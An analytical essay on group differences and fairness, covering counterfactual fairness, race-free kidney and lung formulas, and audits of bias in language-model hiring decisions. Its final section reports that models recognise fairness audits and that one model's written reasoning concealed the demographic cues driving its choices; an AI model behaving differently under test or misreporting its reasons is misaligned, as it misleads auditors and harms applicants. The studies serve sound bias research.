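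In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas, who defends hereditarianism, warns that social policies based on environmental theories may fail if those theories are wrong. The warning is sensible, but a policy that targets the wrong environmental cause will also fail, and a trial can usually show whether a policy works before anyone has explained the group difference.

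The same applies to a system that decides who gets help. Suppose a school uses a model to find the pupils most likely to fail mathematics and gives them tutoring. Two pupils have the same predicted risk, one because of missed lessons and the other because of poor eyesight. Tutoring might raise the first pupil's score by ten points and the second's by one, while glasses would do the reverse. The school needs to know how much each kind of help would improve each pupil's score, but a model trained only to predict failure doesn't estimate this.

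### Are unequal outcomes evidence of discrimination?

Rushton and Jensen accept that equal rights and social welfare rest on moral and political philosophy, not on the cause of the IQ gap, but they think the cause matters more to claims of discrimination. They contrast two models described by Richard Herrnstein. In the *discrimination model*, groups would do about equally well if nobody discriminated, so an unequal outcome is evidence of discrimination. In the *distributional model*, groups differ on average in traits that affect success, so outcomes would be unequal even under fair treatment. Rushton and Jensen argue that genetic evidence favours the distributional model. People who allege discrimination would then have to show that an employer had acted on race itself, not on differences in performance associated with it.

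The writer Ibram X. Kendi defends nearly the opposite presumption. He wants the US Constitution to state that "racial inequity is evidence of racist policy" (quoted in Tezuka, 2026, *The Equality Paradox*).

The strength of such evidence depends on how often unequal outcomes occur without discrimination. Suppose 10% of employers discriminate, and 90% of these discriminating employers hire noticeably fewer Black applicants. If Black and white applicants are equally qualified, perhaps 5% of fair employers will show a similar disparity by chance. Two-thirds of the employers with a disparity would then be discriminating. Now suppose qualifications differ, so that half of the fair employers show a disparity. In that case, only about 17% of the employers with a disparity would be discriminating.

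Rushton and Jensen are right that differences in qualifications weaken the inference from a disparity to discrimination. But the 17% is the same whether genes, bad schools or family habits produced the difference. Rushton and Jensen concede this when they say that the distributional model could also fit Thomas Sowell's theory of cultural traditions. We can ask whether a particular employer's applicants were equally qualified without settling the genetic question.

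Tezuka, a pseudonymous author who takes no position on the genetic hypothesis, argues that assuming all groups have equal average ability has itself led to discrimination, especially against high-achieving groups whose success people then regard as illegitimate. This argument doesn't depend on a genetic explanation. If Asian American pupils do better because they work harder, as Hsin and Xie's findings suggest, their success isn't evidence that anyone favoured them.

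A defender of Kendi could reply that the policies include past ones, such as segregated schooling, that caused the differences in qualifications. That may well be true of much of the Black-White gap, and it would be a reason to act on schools or wealth even if employers were fair. But we still can't presume that policy causes every gap, because selective migration and other causes can also produce large ones. For example, Indian Americans' high incomes aren't evidence of a policy against white Americans.

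Researchers can also test for discrimination directly by sending employers fictitious applications. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a better résumé increased callbacks more for white names than for Black ones, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). Testing a scoring program is easier, since an auditor can submit the same application thousands of times and change only the name. Such a test would not detect an irrelevant job requirement that excludes more people from one group, so a disparity is still a good reason to check whether the requirements predict performance.

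### Do people deserve what they inherit?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents, or the family circumstances that help to develop them. He accepted higher pay for talented people only in a system that made the worst-off as well off as possible, for instance by attracting more people into medicine. Some people hold nearly the opposite view of inherited advantages, that a genetic cause would make a gap fairer because nobody would be to blame for it. *Luck egalitarians*, such as G. A. Cohen, put more weight on choice than Rawls did. They hold that society should compensate people for disadvantages they could not avoid, but not for those that result from their own choices.

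The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden applied this kind of reasoning to behaviour genetics in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021). Since people don't choose their genes, she argues, genetic influences on income and schooling strengthen the case for arranging society to benefit those who were unlucky. Her argument concerns differences between individuals, and she does not accept a genetic explanation of racial gaps. But the argument would also apply to those gaps if they turned out to be partly genetic.

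*Inevitable Differences*, a critical book on human variation, replies that social differences may often be "just deserts", with bad behaviour leading to poverty and good behaviour to success. It objects that Harden emphasises human variety but ends up demanding equal outcomes, as Kendi does from the opposite premise. This misdescribes Harden's position, since Rawls's principle allows unequal outcomes. The book's appeal to behaviour is a more serious objection, but it needs an account of how much credit people deserve for behaviour that is partly inherited. Luck egalitarians have the reverse difficulty, because if every trait comes from genes and upbringing, it is hard to say what anyone is responsible for.

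Libertarians can avoid this problem because they don't base ownership on desert. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that if fans freely pay to watch a talented basketball player, the player is entitled to the money, wherever the talent came from. Meritocrats usually defend selection by ability because it serves other people. Patients, for example, want a competent surgeon whether or not the surgeon deserves that competence. However, Michael Young invented the word "meritocracy" for a 1958 satire in which, as Abdellaoui and colleagues describe it, an aristocracy of talent replaces one of birth and leaves behind a disenfranchised lower class.

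Children choose neither their genes nor the culture they grow up in. A ten-year-old whose parents never read aloud is no more responsible for any trouble reading than one who inherited dyslexia. Adults can change some habits, and we reasonably hold them more responsible for these, but other cultural traits are hard to change. Few people completely lose a childhood accent, for example. And even if some members of a group made choices they could have avoided, that is no reason to blame an applicant who chose differently.

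When a decision system selects people, these theories disagree mostly about what should follow, such as pay, taxes and help for those who lose out. A luck egalitarian can want hospitals to hire the best surgeons and still want the government to tax those surgeons heavily. The theories disagree more about who should get university places, because selection there also determines who gets the chance to acquire skills.

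### Equal status and political consequences

A group difference in ability would not make its members matter less. Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, writes that "equality is a moral idea, not an assertion of fact". The philosopher's advice to egalitarians is not to insist that every genetic explanation must be false, but to make clear that the claim to equality never depended on it. Thomas Jefferson had made a similar point when he wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons. (Jefferson owned slaves all the same.)

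For Singer, equality means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, which doesn't always mean treating everyone the same. A commenter on the published excerpt objected that a defender of slavery could claim to satisfy this principle by insisting that slavery was in the interests of the enslaved. That claim would be grossly false, but the objection suggests that equal consideration should come with rights that don't depend on someone else's view of what is good for a person. In a scoring system, Singer's principle would require designers to treat wrongful rejections that do equal harm as equally serious, whatever the applicant's group.

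Cofnas still thinks the empirical question has large political consequences. In *Four Reasons Why Heterodox Academy Failed* (2022), he writes that what he calls "wokeism" assumes that all groups have the same distribution of innate potential and that past or present racism or sexism causes every difference favouring white people or men. He says the ideology "stands or falls on this empirical claim", and he doubts that cultural explanations have enough empirical support to undermine the ideology. According to Singer (2024), Cofnas wants conservatives to defeat it by challenging the taboo on genetic explanations.

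The claim can be false even if there are no genetic differences between groups. Groups could have identical innate potential and still differ because of culture, migration or the age of their members. Cofnas caused outrage by saying that under a colour-blind system Black people would disappear from most high-profile positions outside sport and entertainment. In *Hereditarianism Without Races?* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026), the philosopher Oliver Traldi observes that this is a claim about qualifications, and that someone who thought culture was the reason could make it too. Even if genes contributed to the gap, employers might still discriminate. Cofnas overstates the evidence when he says that nothing seriously casts doubt on the hereditarian explanation. Eyferth's German study and the narrowing of the gap both count against its stronger versions.

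He may still be right about the politics, because people sometimes draw conclusions that don't follow. In a passage that Tezuka quotes, Steven Pinker describes the fear that if people saw differences in average intelligence as genetic, they might use them to prejudge individual African Americans. Under Kelley's formula, a genetic cause would be no new reason to do this, but people might do it anyway.

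### Counterfactual fairness

One formal criterion does refer to causes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Applying this criterion requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about the person.

Suppose an employer hires anyone who scores at least 75 on a test, and people in group B score 10 points lower than they would have in group A. An applicant from group B scores 70. The calculation has three steps:

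1. Work back from the score to the applicant's *background factors*, meaning whatever affects the score apart from group membership. Here they are worth 70 + 10 = 80.
2. Change the group from B to A and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recalculate the score, which is now 80.

The employer rejects the applicant but would have hired the same person if they had belonged to group A, so the decision is not counterfactually fair. Adding 10 points to every score from group B would make it counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues show that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that group membership doesn't affect.

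The cause of the 10 points doesn't affect this criterion, but it does affect how well the adjusted score measures the applicant's current skill.

| Why group B scores 10 points lower | Applicant's present skill | Counterfactually fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair test questions | 80 | 80 |
| Worse schools | 70 | 80 |
| Genetic differences | 70 | 80 |

Kusner and colleagues say that the causes of a protected characteristic, such as the mother's race, should normally count as protected too. Ancestry would be one of those causes, which explains the last row even though a person's race doesn't cause their genes. If the questions are unfair, the adjustment makes the employer's estimate more accurate. In the other two cases, the employer would be hiring on the skill the applicant might have had, which is easier to defend for a training scheme than for a job that starts immediately.

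Leaving race out of the model doesn't satisfy the criterion. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. One racial group also likes red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race, it will overcharge this group. Including race lets the insurer separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

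In the hiring example, if background factors have the same distribution in both groups, the adjustment also produces equal hiring rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity (2022)* argues that the two criteria are more or less the same in general. Silva (2024), who helped devise counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, pointing out that equal hiring rates don't show what would have happened to an individual in the other group. An employer who hired the best 30% of group A and the worst 30% of group B would achieve demographic parity, but would reject a strong applicant from group B who would have been hired as a member of group A.

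Designers may also think that group membership can legitimately affect a decision by some routes. Phenomenal World (2019) describes a *path-specific* version of the criterion, which allows effects that follow those routes. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts the standard example, graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant. Whether the overall gap was fair depends on how one judges the reasons for women's choices and the way the university divided places between departments. Here the cause of the difference does matter to the verdict, but only together with a moral judgement about that cause.

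### Is there such a person?

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning (2021)* points out that designers must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. If the applicant had belonged to group A since birth, better schools might have raised the score to 80, and by this comparison the rejection is unfair. If only the group recorded on the application had changed, the score would still be 70 and the employer would still reject the applicant, so by this comparison the same decision is fair.

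*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly? (2026)* notes that changing a loan applicant's race while keeping the same postcode can produce a combination that is rare or absent in a segregated city. It instead compares applicants with real people from the other group who have similar finances, but doesn't claim that these matches show what would have happened to the same person if their race were different.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats white men. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that people can change the signs of race in this way. But on the view that society constructed racial categories through slavery, segregation and immigration law, race is more than its signs. It also affects what a person's other characteristics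 mean to people, so two applicants who differ "only" in race are not otherwise identical.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend this to sex. Causal models assume *modularity*, meaning that one can change a single cause without changing the other relationships in the model. In the Berkeley example, a modeller draws an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that expectations about what women study are part of what it means socially to be a woman, so sex is not a separate trait that a modeller could change while keeping those expectations fixed.

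The most common reply, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe it, defines the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race, which an experimenter can change by changing a name. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks" so that researchers can study components such as skin colour or neighbourhood one at a time. Mossé and colleagues argue that race itself can be a cause. They compare it to the colour red in an experiment where a bird is trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nothing can be red without being some particular shade. In the same way, one can change race only by changing some of the things that make it up, and a researcher has to specify which ones.

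Mossé and colleagues' answer preserves causal claims about race, but it doesn't settle which components a fair comparison should change. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is therefore strongest against claims about how a whole life would have gone. It is weaker against experiments that change the name on a résumé, which only need to show that an employer responded to the name. An auditor can check whether an employer would treat an applicant's résumé differently under another name, but nobody can run an experiment to find out whether that applicant would have scored 80 if born into group A.

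## What happened when medicine took race out of its formulas?

For decades, American doctors used formulas that gave Black and white patients different results from the same test readings. Medical researchers have removed race from at least eight such formulas since 2020, according to *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026). The formulas for kidney and lung function show what patients gained and lost.

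### Estimating kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast it leaves the blood, which is impractical for routine care. Laboratories therefore estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that kidneys remove. A high level suggests poor filtering, but it can also mean the patient is muscular or has just eaten meat.

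For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are:

2009: GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives 62 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't, so he appears to have kidney disease only if he isn't Black. The 2021 equation gives 58 in both cases.

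The 2009 equation included the factor of 1.159 because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR. Doctors often attributed this to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls a misconception and a stereotype. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues looked for other explanations. Kaiser Permanente (2021) reports that Black patients had 10.7% more creatinine than other patients of the same age, sex and measured kidney function, and that adjusting for muscle mass and many other factors didn't remove the difference. Creatinine was also 1.3% higher for each additional ten percentage points of African ancestry, but the cause of the difference is unknown.

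### Did the new equation make estimates more accurate?

The developers of both equations compared them with direct measurements in 579 Black adults and 3,471 others. In the table, a positive error means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Median error, Black adults | Median error, others | Within 30% of true value, Black adults | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85% | 90% |
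| 2009, race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86% | 90% |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87% | 87% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 91% | 91% |

Some hospitals had deleted the race factor, which made Black patients' kidneys look considerably worse than they were. For the 2021 equation, the developers instead refitted the formula to everyone together, which spreads the error over both groups. In this sample, the old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, as its critics said. The new one makes them look less healthy than they were by about the same amount, and the difference in error between the groups grew from about 3 units to about 7.5.

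The developers estimated that the switch would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, an increase of about 620,000 people. Among other adults, the number classified as having it would fall by more than three million. Some of the newly diagnosed will get useful treatment earlier, while others will get a diagnosis they don't need.

Measuring *cystatin C*, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, avoids most of this trade-off. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of several equations and found that 82.6% of creatinine-only estimates for Black participants were within 30% of the true value, compared with 88.1% when the equation also used cystatin C. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine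 and cystatin C*, found a similar gain among 1,167 English patients, from 88.0% to 94.9% for the 2021 equations. Only 60 of those patients were Black, so the study provides little evidence about Black patients in particular.

Cystatin C has practical drawbacks. In England the test costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. Results also vary between laboratories' machines. Lamb and colleagues' machine read too high, and before they corrected for this, only 72.5% of the kidney function estimates from cystatin C alone were within 30% of the true value. The correction raised that to 89.5%.

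The main worry about removing race is that lower estimates of kidney function will lead doctors to withhold drugs from Black patients or reduce their doses. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues, based on 340 Black patients in early trials of cancer drugs. Without the race factor, the number who would be refused a drug or given an adjusted dose rose by 61 to 163%, depending on the drug. This suggests possible harm, but the simulation deleted the factor from the 2009 equation, which lowers Black patients' estimates more than switching to the 2021 equation does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* tested the 2021 equation on data from 300 Black patients and found little effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs or on who could take them.

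A task force of American kidney specialists recommended that every US laboratory adopt the 2021 equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Five years later, health systems had adopted it unevenly, McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity*. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for medication decisions to use race-free estimates too.

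### Waiting for a kidney

In the United States, a patient not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated GFR is 20 or lower. The race factor could raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 21, for example, so that patient had to get sicker before the wait could begin. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022, according to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data. In January 2023, the network began backdating the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed.

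Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results using records of 181,314 kidney transplant candidates. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received wait-time corrections by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) when the policy began, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Their transplant rate then fell slowly, but it fell at the same pace among other candidates, so the decline doesn't show that the policy's effect wore off.

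Moving some candidates up the kidney waiting list usually moves others down. If every additional transplant had come at other candidates' expense, those candidates' transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in that rate, and their confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 1.8 per 1,000. A growing supply of kidneys may have offset some of the effect.

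At one transplant centre, 274 Black patients qualified for a waiting-time correction but only 109 received one, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory records they needed as proof. The rules published by OPTN (2025), the transplant network, limit corrections to candidates registered as Black, so a hospital that had deleted race from its records couldn't have identified the eligible patients.

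### What is a normal lung?

Doctors test lung function with a spirometer, which measures how much air a patient can force out. They compare the reading with those of healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height, and often treat anything below the 5th percentile as abnormal. Black Americans have lower average readings than white Americans of the same height, which defenders of slavery once used as evidence of inferiority. Equations published in 2012 set separate standards by race.

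Part of the gap comes from body shape. Black Americans have, on average, longer legs and shorter trunks than white Americans of the same height, which leaves less room for the lungs. Ancestry may matter in other ways too, since Rajesh Kumar and colleagues found in 2010 that African Americans with more African ancestry had lower lung function readings. But as with test scores, ancestry among unrelated people is also correlated with family history and living conditions. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* accepts that ancestry contributes, but says that race is a poor substitute for it and that environmental exposures also affect lungs. A non-smoker who grew up breathing polluted air can still count as healthy, so the damage from pollution becomes part of the standard for that person's group.

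An invented example shows why the cause of a gap between groups matters. Suppose healthy adults in two groups average 4.0 and 3.5 litres on a lung test, with an SD of 0.5 litres. Separate standards put the 5th percentile at about 3.2 litres for the first group and 2.7 for the second, while a single standard halfway between them puts the limit at about 2.9. If the gap comes from body shape, the single standard wrongly labels 13% of healthy people in the second group as abnormal, instead of 5%. If it comes from pollution, separate standards hide the harm, because someone in the second group who would have scored 3.3 litres in clean air but scores 2.8 passes as normal.

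In 2022 researchers published a single set of equations, GLI Global, which averages the racial standards. The American Thoracic Society recommended it the next year. A 2024 study used data from 369,077 people to project how the switch would change classifications across the United States.

| Outcome | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
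| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Adults whose lungs would disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The same reclassification can therefore help a veteran seeking compensation and harm an applicant to a fire department. In one experiment, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer when they saw race-neutral results. This could deprive some patients of a cure and spare others an operation their lungs could not withstand.

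It is less clear whether the new labels are more accurate. If Black Americans' lower readings were harmless, a given reading should be less dangerous for a Black patient than for a white one. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which low readings had similar implications for mortality regardless of race, which suggests that racial standards hide some illness. However, Black Americans also die younger for reasons unrelated to their lungs, so their lower readings could still be harmless despite these findings.

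In the 2024 projection, the old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. At the usual cut-off, the new equations flagged more of the Black patients who had or developed these problems, but also more of those who didn't. Among white and Hispanic patients, they flagged fewer of both.

Studies of hospital patients have found changes in the same direction. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that the number of Black patients classified as having restricted lungs rose by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, at a hospital serving poorer patients, fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients had normal results under the new equations. These studies don't show whether the changes in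 classification improved anyone's health. In a 2025 article, Khazanchi and other researchers called for a remedy for workers who may have been undercompensated under the old standards, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*.

### When a single standard mislabels healthy people

In one common blood test, using the same standard for everyone caused harm. Doctors count neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, to check for infection risk and bone marrow disease. People with the Duffy-null blood type have two copies of a genetic variant that keeps a protein called the Duffy antigen off their red blood cells. They have fewer neutrophils circulating in their blood, but they do not get more infections.

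At least 80% of sub-Saharan Africans have this blood type, compared with fewer than 1% of people whose ancestors came from Europe or Asia, according to *Management of Graves Disease With Co-Existing Duffy-Null Phenotype*. Because laboratories' normal ranges don't account for it, people with it have had needless bone marrow biopsies, been excluded from drug trials or had to stop chemotherapy early. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* reports that the standard range classified 50.9% of the blood donors studied in one Saudi province as abnormal.

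A separate range for Black patients would fix only part of the problem. *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* describes patients referred to a specialist for low neutrophil counts. The Duffy-null type explained the counts of 41 of the 53 Black patients, 5 of the 10 Hispanic patients and 1 of the 8 white patients. Doctors who relied on race would have sent those six Hispanic and white patients for unnecessary tests, and might have missed an illness in the other 12 Black patients. Most blood banks can test for the Duffy type directly.

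### Kidneys from Black donors

Differences in the gene *APOL1* do cause illness. Some variants spread in sub-Saharan Africa because they protected people against sleeping sickness, but having two of them raises the risk of kidney disease. About 13% of Black Americans have two, according to *Contextual factors of implementing APOL1 genetic testing*. The evidence for a genetic cause of a group difference is much stronger here than for test scores, because researchers know the gene and can compare people of similar ancestry with and without the variants.

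US transplant centres used to rate donated kidneys with an index that raised the estimated risk of failure by about 20% if the donor was Black. But *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation* reports that only kidneys from donors with two risk variants of that gene do worse. *The application of genetic testing technology in kidney transplantation* reports that these kidneys are nearly twice as likely to fail in the long run. If 13% of Black donors' kidneys have double the usual risk and the rest have the usual risk, the average risk is 13% higher, which would account for most of the 20%. The index therefore overstated the risk for most Black donors' kidneys, which made hospitals more likely to discard them, and understated it for the kidneys with two risk variants.

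In one analysis, the donor's race no longer predicted failure once the researchers included *APOL1*, although *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes that later results are mixed. The transplant network has since removed race from the index, and Booker (2025) monitored the first six months of the change in *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*. Removing race stops the index from penalising the 87% of Black donors without two risk variants, but only a genetic test can identify the other 13%. Knowing the gene also gives researchers a target for treatment. In a small 2023 trial, a drug that blocks the APOL1 protein roughly halved the protein in patients' urine, a sign of kidney damage.

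Doctors can still use race to decide whom to test. If hospitals offer *APOL1* tests only to donors they consider Black, they will miss carriers who look white or identify as Hispanic. For the Duffy type, doctors can choose by blood count instead. Researchers who studied 115 children with low neutrophil counts found that the Duffy-null variant explained 49 of the cases, and recommended testing any child who has a low count but no severe infection or other blood abnormality.

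## How do language models treat group membership?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, picks up associations with groups from its training text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If 85% of the sentences about nurses that contain a pronoun use "she", the model will learn to predict "she" about 85% of the time in such sentences, whatever the real share of women in nursing. It learns in the same way from census reports, novels and racist forums, and nothing at this stage separates facts from stereotypes. The model has no race factor that developers could delete, so they can't remove race by replacing one formula, as laboratories did with the kidney equation.

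In *post-training*, developers then teach the model to follow instructions and avoid offensive replies, using example answers and rankings of responses. Models produce some of this material. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has Claude write training conversations and rank possible responses using a published set of principles. Post-training changes which associations a model acts on but doesn't necessarily erase them. In a hiring test with 111 résumés, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals behind hiring decisions differed between demographic groups even when the decisions didn't directly show a difference.

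A language model may have to make a decision about a person, describe a group, or explain why groups differ. A model that does one of these well will not necessarily do the others well.

### Choosing between job applicants

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked an early version of Claude to make hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, varying only the person's age, race and gender. The model tended to favour women and non-white people. Telling it to ignore demographic characteristics removed most of the difference.

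*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with the method Kline and colleagues had used on large employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. The two applications in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

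The preference for women also appears outside the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that in a Japanese setting, five models together rated candidates with female names 0.16 points higher than identical candidates with male names. The difference wasn't significant for one of the five models.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, investigated whether post-training is responsible. They gave 29 models pairs of invented résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status outright. Each model made 70,800 comparisons across 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

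Wang, Shen and Thaler then compared ten post-trained models with versions without post-training. Their figures imply that post-training raised the advantage from about 3% to 13% for women and from 2% to 10% for Black candidates, and the penalty for disabled candidates from 3% to 8%. But the models without post-training were close to guessing, since they hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352%, so much of the increase in demographic effects may have occurred because the models were no longer close to guessing. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10 to 50%, and the penalty for disability shrank.

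Name effects seem to be smaller in the newest models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the applicants' names signalled race and gender. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than white ones, which may be a real but tiny advantage. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race the study measured. The rankings for lending and emergency care were less precise, so small effects there are still possible.

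Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise the usual kind of audit. When given four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equal, and when asked about the purpose of the request, most called it a test of fairness or bias. When the applications differed in quality, the models volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time and still showed no detectable racial preference, so recognising the test doesn't explain the null result. But a company that tests its hiring system only with identical résumés may learn little, because the system will rank every applicant equal.

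### Prompts and internal edits

Telling a model to ignore race works well in simple tests but can fail in realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models four instructions against bias, and interview rates for Black and white names were nearly equal. They then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity.

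The models' explanations did not show that demographic signals had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning, which contained only ordinary comments about skills.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They recorded the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between these averages gave a direction corresponding to race. As the model read each résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the averages, and they did the same for gender. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The method also worked when the only clue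 to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college.

The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to four open models. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The experiment couldn't show whether the edited models chose better workers, because it had no data on how anyone performed in the job. The missing data matter because Parikh and colleagues found that removing group information often made predictions less accurate.

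It isn't clear whether the newest models still have the problem that Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, and the older models also looked fair on prompts like that.

Models also write texts that people use to make decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries and found that the applicant's name mainly affected the summaries' evaluative wording, not the facts they reported. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't correct for this.

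### Dialect and other indirect cues

People reveal their background in how they write as well as in their names. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they sentenced speakers of African American English to death 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for speakers of standard English. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions. Post-training seems to have made the models' responses more polite when race was mentioned, without stopping race from affecting them when the cue was indirect.

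Those models are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested three small models on 15 pairs of sentences in two dialects. The models nearly always called speakers of both dialects unlikely to cause trouble, but Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 tended to infer limited education and lower social class from African American English. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that most models rated speakers of Straattaal, a multiethnic way of speaking Dutch, in line with stereotypes, especially on social class. A test that varies only names would miss these effects.

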